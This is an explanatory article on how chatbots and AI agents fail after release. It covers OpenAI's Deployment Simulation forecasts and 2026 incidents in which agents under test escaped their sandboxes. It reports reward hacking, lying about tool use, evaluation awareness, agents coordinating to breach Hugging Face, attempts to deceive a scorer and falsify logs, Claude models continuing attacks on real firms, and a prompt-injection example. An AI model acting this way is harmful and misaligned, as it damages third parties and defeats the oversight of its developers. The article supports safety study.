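# Chatbots and AI Agents in Production: How They Fail After Release and Which Uses Are Most Exposed

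## From a model in testing to a product in use

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. An AI agent can also operate other software to run code, send messages or buy things. Most current chatbots and agents are built on a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Companies test these models before releasing them to the public. Software engineers say that a system is "in production" once real people depend on it. Failures still occur at that point, some trivial and some serious. This section follows one model from testing into two products to show why.

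### One model in three settings

*Model* here means the trained network alone, before anyone gives it instructions, tools or an interface. The developer is the company that trains it. In the developer's laboratory, an evaluator tests the model by sending it a thousand prewritten questions and scoring the replies. The evaluator then discards the replies, so nobody acts on them.

An online shoe shop then pays for access to the same model. Its staff write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything. It tells the model to help with orders, stay polite and never promise a refund after thirty days. The staff also add a chat window, a connection to the order records, a filter for abusive messages and a log. Once customers use it, the whole assembly is a deployed system, and the shop is its deployer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*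 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. The shoe shop is only a deployer. It has no say in how the developer trained the model, and the developer knows nothing about the shop's refund policy.

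*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many differently branded products at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides oversight between developers, who should build the controls that let a person check or pause an agent, and deployers, who should decide how closely to supervise which actions.

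In the third setting, a software firm connects the model to a programmer's computer. The programmer asks for a bug fix. The system opens some files, edits them, runs the firm's test suite, reads the error messages and tries again. Each of these actions is a tool call, and a system that works through tool calls is an agent. A chatbot produces a reply that a person reads and may act on. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm through what their users do next, whereas an agent can cause it directly. If the shoe shop lets its chat window issue refunds without a clerk, the shop is running an agent, even though the window still looks like a chatbot. For their index, Staufer and colleagues set a higher bar, which includes making at least three tool calls without help and being able to change things on a computer as well as look at them.

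Autonomy is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Staufer and colleagues use a scale that grades it by the user's role, which runs from least to most autonomy as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Much of a system's autonomy depends on its settings. For example, a programmer can set a coding agent to ask before every command or let it run unattended.

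Agents and chatbots that read outside material are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, the coding agent might open a file from the internet containing a line that tells it to copy the firm's passwords to a stranger's website. The model receives both the programmer's request and the stranger's line as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Training against such attacks has helped, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, records that their success rates fell over that year.

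### The stages, and who is watching at each

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and note that the stages overlap and that different companies may carry them out. Failures are easier to understand if the early stages are grouped together and the later ones are divided more finely.

| Stage | Who supplies the inputs | What the system can touch | Who would notice a failure |
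|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's staff and contractors, with text from the internet | The developer's own computers and practice versions of tools | Researchers who read scores and samples |
| Evaluation | Test writers, and experts hired to attack the system | By design, a sealed copy of the tools | The evaluator, if a test looks for that failure |
| Internal use | Employees | Real company files and code | The employee at the keyboard, often an expert |
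| Staged release | A limited group of customers | Those customers' real data and accounts | The company's monitoring staff, and customers who complain |
| General use | Anyone, along with whatever web pages and emails the system reads | Whatever deployers and users have connected | Often only the user, or a third party whom the action hits |
| Update | The same people, with the same habits | The same accounts as before | Users whose old way of working breaks, or a deployer that repeats its tests |
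| Retirement | People and software still relying on the old version | Any access that nobody has withdrawn | Deployers whose product depended on it |

The last column matters most. Early on, the people who could notice a failure are paid to look for one and know what a correct result looks like. After general release, the only person who sees the failure may be a customer who asked because she did not know the answer. If the shop's chatbot invents a refund rule, she has no reason to doubt it until a clerk refuses the refund.

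The two bottom rows are easy to forget, but a product can still change after it has been tested. The developer may replace the model or the shop may edit its system prompt, and either change can undo behaviour that an earlier test confirmed. Some changes do not involve the model. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether an agent that was running correctly can break when the computers hosting it are restarted, replaced or shut down.

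### What release changes

Testers tend to ask a model one neatly phrased question at a time and have no stake in the reply. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. These users will include children, people who are ill and people in crisis, and many of them will not say so. Some will also talk for hours. Each reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so by the hundredth message the model is responding to an input that no list of single questions contains.

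For the coding agent, the larger change is in how much damage a mistake can do. In a sealed test environment, a mistaken deletion removes only a copy. The released agent may hold live credentials, the passwords and keys that open the firm's real systems, and it reads files that strangers wrote. Either is manageable alone, but when they are combined, an attacker could steal the credentials by planting a prompt injection in a file.

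Developers can test for these problems up to a point by writing longer and messier tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this approach is limited for agents. Their appeal is that they work out their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single replies. The paper concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run. It seems right about the limits of test coverage, but it leaves open how well a tired reviewer can supervise an agent. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and that tests have become less reliable as models more often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

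Deployers test under worse conditions than developers do. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who build products on language models, describes them trying to judge hard-to-define qualities with limited resources and tight deadlines. The shoe shop, as a deployer, can buy a model with an excellent test record, but only the shop can check whether the finished chatbot gets the shop's refund rule right.

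### Why a clean test says little about rare failures

Even a test that perfectly resembled real use would miss things, for a reason that is pure arithmetic. Take a failure that occurs in one reply out of 100,000. If each reply carries the same small chance *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.00001, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding a failure. If the released system produces 100 million replies, the expected number of failures is 100 million × 0.00001, or 1,000.

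An evaluator would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. If a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 300,000 failures over 100 million replies. For an agent, the relevant count is tool calls, so ten million tasks of ten steps each create 100 million chances to fail.

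Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also show that some queries are riskier than others. For each query, they estimated the probability that it would produce a given harmful behaviour. Many queries that looked safe after one reply had a small but nonzero probability of doing so, and a few of the riskiest queries accounted for much of the danger. A failed attack may therefore succeed when repeated word for word.

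This unevenness can help forecast risk after release. Jones and colleagues measured how the highest probabilities rose as they added queries, then extended the curve to volumes they had not tested. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is better than waiting until someone is harmed, but an error of that size could mean a thousand failures instead of a hundred. The method also needs test queries that resemble real ones, and queries after release differ from those used in testing.

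### What a production agent looked like in 2025

Many failures don't show up in testing, and in 2025 many companies kept their agents under close control. The fullest account is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use and surveyed practitioners, narrowing 306 responses to 86 systems in production or in a pilot phase.

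The typical agent in the study is modest. It serves people rather than other software, and its users are more often a company's own employees (52%) than outside customers (40%). Of the 60 systems for which respondents answered the question, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 (70%) used a model as its developer sold it, giving it instructions but no further training. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate the results. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could name several methods; 74% relied on human checking, and 52% also had a second model grade the output.

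One of the interviewed teams built an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent completes each step on its own but cannot depart from the sequence. Most of the teams made an unreliable component usable in this way, by fixing the order of steps, limiting the agent to reading data or working in an isolated copy of the system, and having an expert check the result. Feedback on the insurance agent is slow, however. The team learns of an error through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval, whereas a coding agent's mistakes often show up within minutes, when the program fails its tests.

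Model updates can also cause problems. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model could break an agent whose instructions they had tuned to the old one, so they kept the old model running alongside it. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) for checking such a switch and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and side-by-side trials.

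These findings warrant some caution because most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and companies willing to talk. It is unlikely to include failed projects. The data also predate the models of 2026. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

Newer surveys come from companies with an interest in the market and ask different questions. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in late November and early December 2025. Of the respondents, 57% had agents in production. Just over half ran tests on prepared examples, and only 37% evaluated their agents on live use.

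*The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, from the investment firm Amplify Partners (2026), surveyed more than 1,000 engineers. Among teams that use agents, the share whose agents can write data as well as read it rose from 52% in 2025 to 89%. Notion (2026), a co-sponsor of the survey, reports that 10% of teams allow only reading, 65% allow writing with a person in the loop, and 25% give their agents full autonomy. In the talk *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, Yaron (2026), the investor who runs the survey, warns that the figures describe the respondents and not the whole industry, and each year's sample is new. The figures also measure permissions, not steps, so they can't be compared directly with the 68% from 2025. Still, such a large rise in write access is hard to explain by sampling alone, and it suggests that the read-only agent, one of the safer designs of 2025, is becoming a minority choice.

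The same survey asked what teams monitor in production. In Yaron's figures, the most common answers were quality, at 56%, and cost, at 48%, while 16% of respondents listed tool-call failures and 15% listed safety or policy violations. Respondents could pick several answers but may have listed only their main concerns, so the true shares could be higher. If the figures are roughly right, though, the person affected will be the first to notice a safety failure in many of these products.

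## OpenAI's forecast of how GPT-5.4 would fail in use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast ChatGPT's failures before users find them. The method, called Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply goes wrong. Most forecasts came within a small factor of the true rate. But across all 20 types of failure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming it would fail as often as its predecessor.

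### Why ordinary tests forecast badly

Test writers can only cover the failures they think of, so every test can miss a new kind of failure. The test prompts are also unusual because developers pick hard ones. Hard prompts help expose weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often those weaknesses appear in normal use.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, says that about 18% of GPT-5.5's replies to the harassment prompts in these tests broke OpenAI's rules. For the ordinary conversations users will have, it estimates a rate of 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower.

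The third problem is evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes it is being tested can behave better in the test than in real use. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment Simulation tries to avoid all three problems by borrowing its prompts from real users. It has five steps.

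1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader, which is another model with written instructions, checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
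5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond or where the conversation would go. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

A larger weakness is that the same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. If it misses some kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too. The two rates would then agree, but both would be too low.

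The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before replying. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users, such as harassment, help with violence and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

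The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. The shoe shop's chatbot from the previous section would run through the API, so none of its conversations could appear in the sample. The rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use by consenting users and are weak evidence about products that other companies build.

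### How blind the forecast was

OpenAI publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, now the main ones, on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until the next day.

This matters because the revision helped. The team had planned to test whether the simulation beat two baselines, the Challenging Prompts and a forecast of no change. The original March forecasts did not clearly beat either. The April forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006), but the team then found an error that had made that baseline look weaker than it was. Correcting it shrank the advantage and raised the p-value to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating this result as confirmatory.

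### Direction of change

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, it may be most useful to forecast whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts on nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts.

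Only four of those 13 changes are from GPT-5.4. The other nine are from earlier releases, which the team simulated after the real results existed. The Challenging Prompts missed three of the 13 on extremism alone, because every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts and the tests could not register any change. In the 14 cases where the real rate moved less than 1.5-fold, the simulation got eight right and the Challenging Prompts nine, about as many as chance would give. The simulation seems to detect large changes well but not small ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a safety test.

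Across 60 pairs from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 10 when the true rate is 20 counts the same as forecasting 100 when it is 200. OpenAI put the median error at 1.5-fold in its post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

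The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some of these failures are a hundred times more common than others, so the forecasts of any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the real rates. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts and the old GPT-5.2 rates both correlate with the actual rates published for GPT-5.4 at just under 0.9.

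### The guess of no change

The comparison with that guess was the study's main planned test. For each category, suppose that the grader flagged *K* of *N* real replies. A forecast rate *p* then receives the score

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. Common failures have more weight in the average than rare ones because their *K* is larger.

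The simulation scored better than the guess of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test how easily chance could produce this result, the team reversed the sign of the score difference in every possible combination of categories. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did (*p* = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation predicts better than assuming no change.

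Williams and colleagues had mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the guess of no change look worse than it was and hid how weak this result was. The *p*-value was 0.20 before the correction. They disclosed the mistake and reported the less favourable result.

The individual categories are more informative than the average. All figures below are flagged replies per 100,000.

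| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. The rate of this common form of dishonesty more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A company that relied on the old rate would have missed it. The simulation was wrong about emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. It forecast a small fall, but the real rate rose two and a half times.

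Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, its forecast was closer than a guess of no change. This comparison favors the simulation because it keeps only the categories in which a guess of no change was badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which those will be. A company reading the forecasts would have seen a large predicted rise in lying about tools and a large predicted fall in calculator hacking, and could not have known that only one of them was right.

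### Calculator hacking and the 21-fold error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks how a 3.9% pay rise would change a salary, the model might enter the calculation into the browsing tool and present the answer as a search result. The number may well be right, but the user wrongly thinks that the model consulted a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the training was meant to teach.

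This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their audit detected it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so running the audit before release would have alerted OpenAI. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a fall when the rate actually rose. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of about three.

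An error like this can have two sources. People may have asked GPT-5.4 different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate the two, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again. The conversations and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. OpenAI then compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written to GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of the change in what people asked.

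Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, unrealistic conditions therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. Their diagnosis is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation, whereas they cannot control what users will ask. But they made it after seeing the error, and it will be better supported if later forecasts avoid errors this large.

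People's requests also change over time. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also edited its system prompts during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### Failures too rare to find

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

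The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold, about one in 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind above that rate, and their audit of real conversations found none. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, which nobody has shown. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing, which is still the better way to look for rare and severe failures.

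### Whether the model could tell

The forecast succeeded most clearly on evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

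| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

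The detector recognised nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, which makes sense, because everything in them up to the final reply is real.

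Two of the three measures depend on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model could be noticing tests less often, or noticing them without writing it down. The same problem affects the forecasts, because the grader reads the model's reasoning to decide, for example, whether it knew that a stated fact was false.

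### Simulating an agent's tools

An unreleased model can regenerate a chatbot's next reply from the text of the conversation. Simulating an agent is harder because its next step also depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Giving the model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They tried it on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, choosing sessions where they could restore the code as it stood at the time. The simulator could consult the original session, run commands in an isolated copy of the code, look up past tool responses and use read-only access to network services.

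To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

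Simulated sessions can also look real without predicting failures correctly. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. The paper includes forecasts for a new agent based on GPT-5.5, but does not check them against that agent's later behaviour. The sessions also came from employees of an AI company, who are more likely than most users to notice when a coding agent goes wrong.

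### Trying it with public conversations

OpenAI designed the method, ran the new model, supplied the grader and measured the outcome. No outside group appears to have repeated the GPT-5.4 study, and none could fully repeat it without OpenAI's private conversations. Press coverage has not provided an independent check either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* said in a subheading that the method had held up, and reported that it predicted the direction of change. The article left out the 21-fold error and the finding that the forecast was no more accurate than a guess of no change.

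OpenAI also tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. The test used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

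Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the honesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, than in the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the test have only one or two user messages, and few resemble work with tools. An outside auditor could use this data to check a chatbot's ordinary replies, but not to check an agent.

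Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an auditing tool built by Anthropic, and the two rankings of them agreed almost perfectly. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. They suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as factual errors and excessive compliance, and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

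### What OpenAI has done with it since

OpenAI was already using an early version of the method when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That model's system card called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI was reporting the results as forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health.

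The same card shows how much the absolute numbers depend on how they are measured. In April, OpenAI had estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment rules in 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, it put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 8.6 per 100,000 and reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's changes to the pipeline caused most of the drop. The company said these changes made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened, and promised to prioritize such checks in future. The GPT-5.5 forecasts therefore never went through the fifth step, which would have shown whether the repairs had worked.

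OpenAI measured the simulation's realism again by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations using the same model. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for the honesty categories, where several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is less reassuring because the earlier simulation badly undercounted that behaviour.

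OpenAI roughly checked its July forecast for coding agents by monitoring employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size in real use, although the rates remained low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other tests also suggest, but some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer catches.

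## Agents under test that reached live systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations. The largest case was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Forecasting how a model will fail in use would not prevent such attacks, because it can only prevent harm that comes after release.

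### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model it never intended to release. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests.

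Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents. But the agents could install software from an internal server that many of them shared and that could fetch files from outside. Through this server, they made contact with each other and eventually reached the internet.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes there and added their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did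 not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they rebuilt it and restricted what agents could do there. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

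METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and that about 1,200 of them discovered a new message board on the rebuilt server. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

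The agents found leaked Hugging Face passwords on the public internet and combined them with flaws in the company's software. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, took credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July, but only because agents had by then begun attacking its own infrastructure. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that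 the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

### Why the agents attacked

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. However, they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how flags were obtained.

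OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR's explanation fits the message board better, because the agents could already produce the flags. Both accounts describe reward hacking, and training had encouraged it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. In some of these cases the agent completed its task that way and was rewarded, which made the behaviour more likely in future.

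OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR published a separate review of the agents' behaviour, but it was narrow. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information. The scope left out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the history of missed warnings and the claims about new safeguards come from OpenAI's account.

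### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes, with two independent layers of network controls. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Before the attack, this monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

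The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes. In June, responders traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue, so better detection alone might not have stopped the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

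### Anthropic's three breaches

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

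The agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. In its instructions, Anthropic incorrectly told the model that it had no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

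- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
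- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable description of how they began, since a model told that everything is simulated has some grounds for treating a real server as part of the exercise. The description is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system and carried on did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. The newest model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and Anthropic warns against reading the three cases as a controlled comparison.

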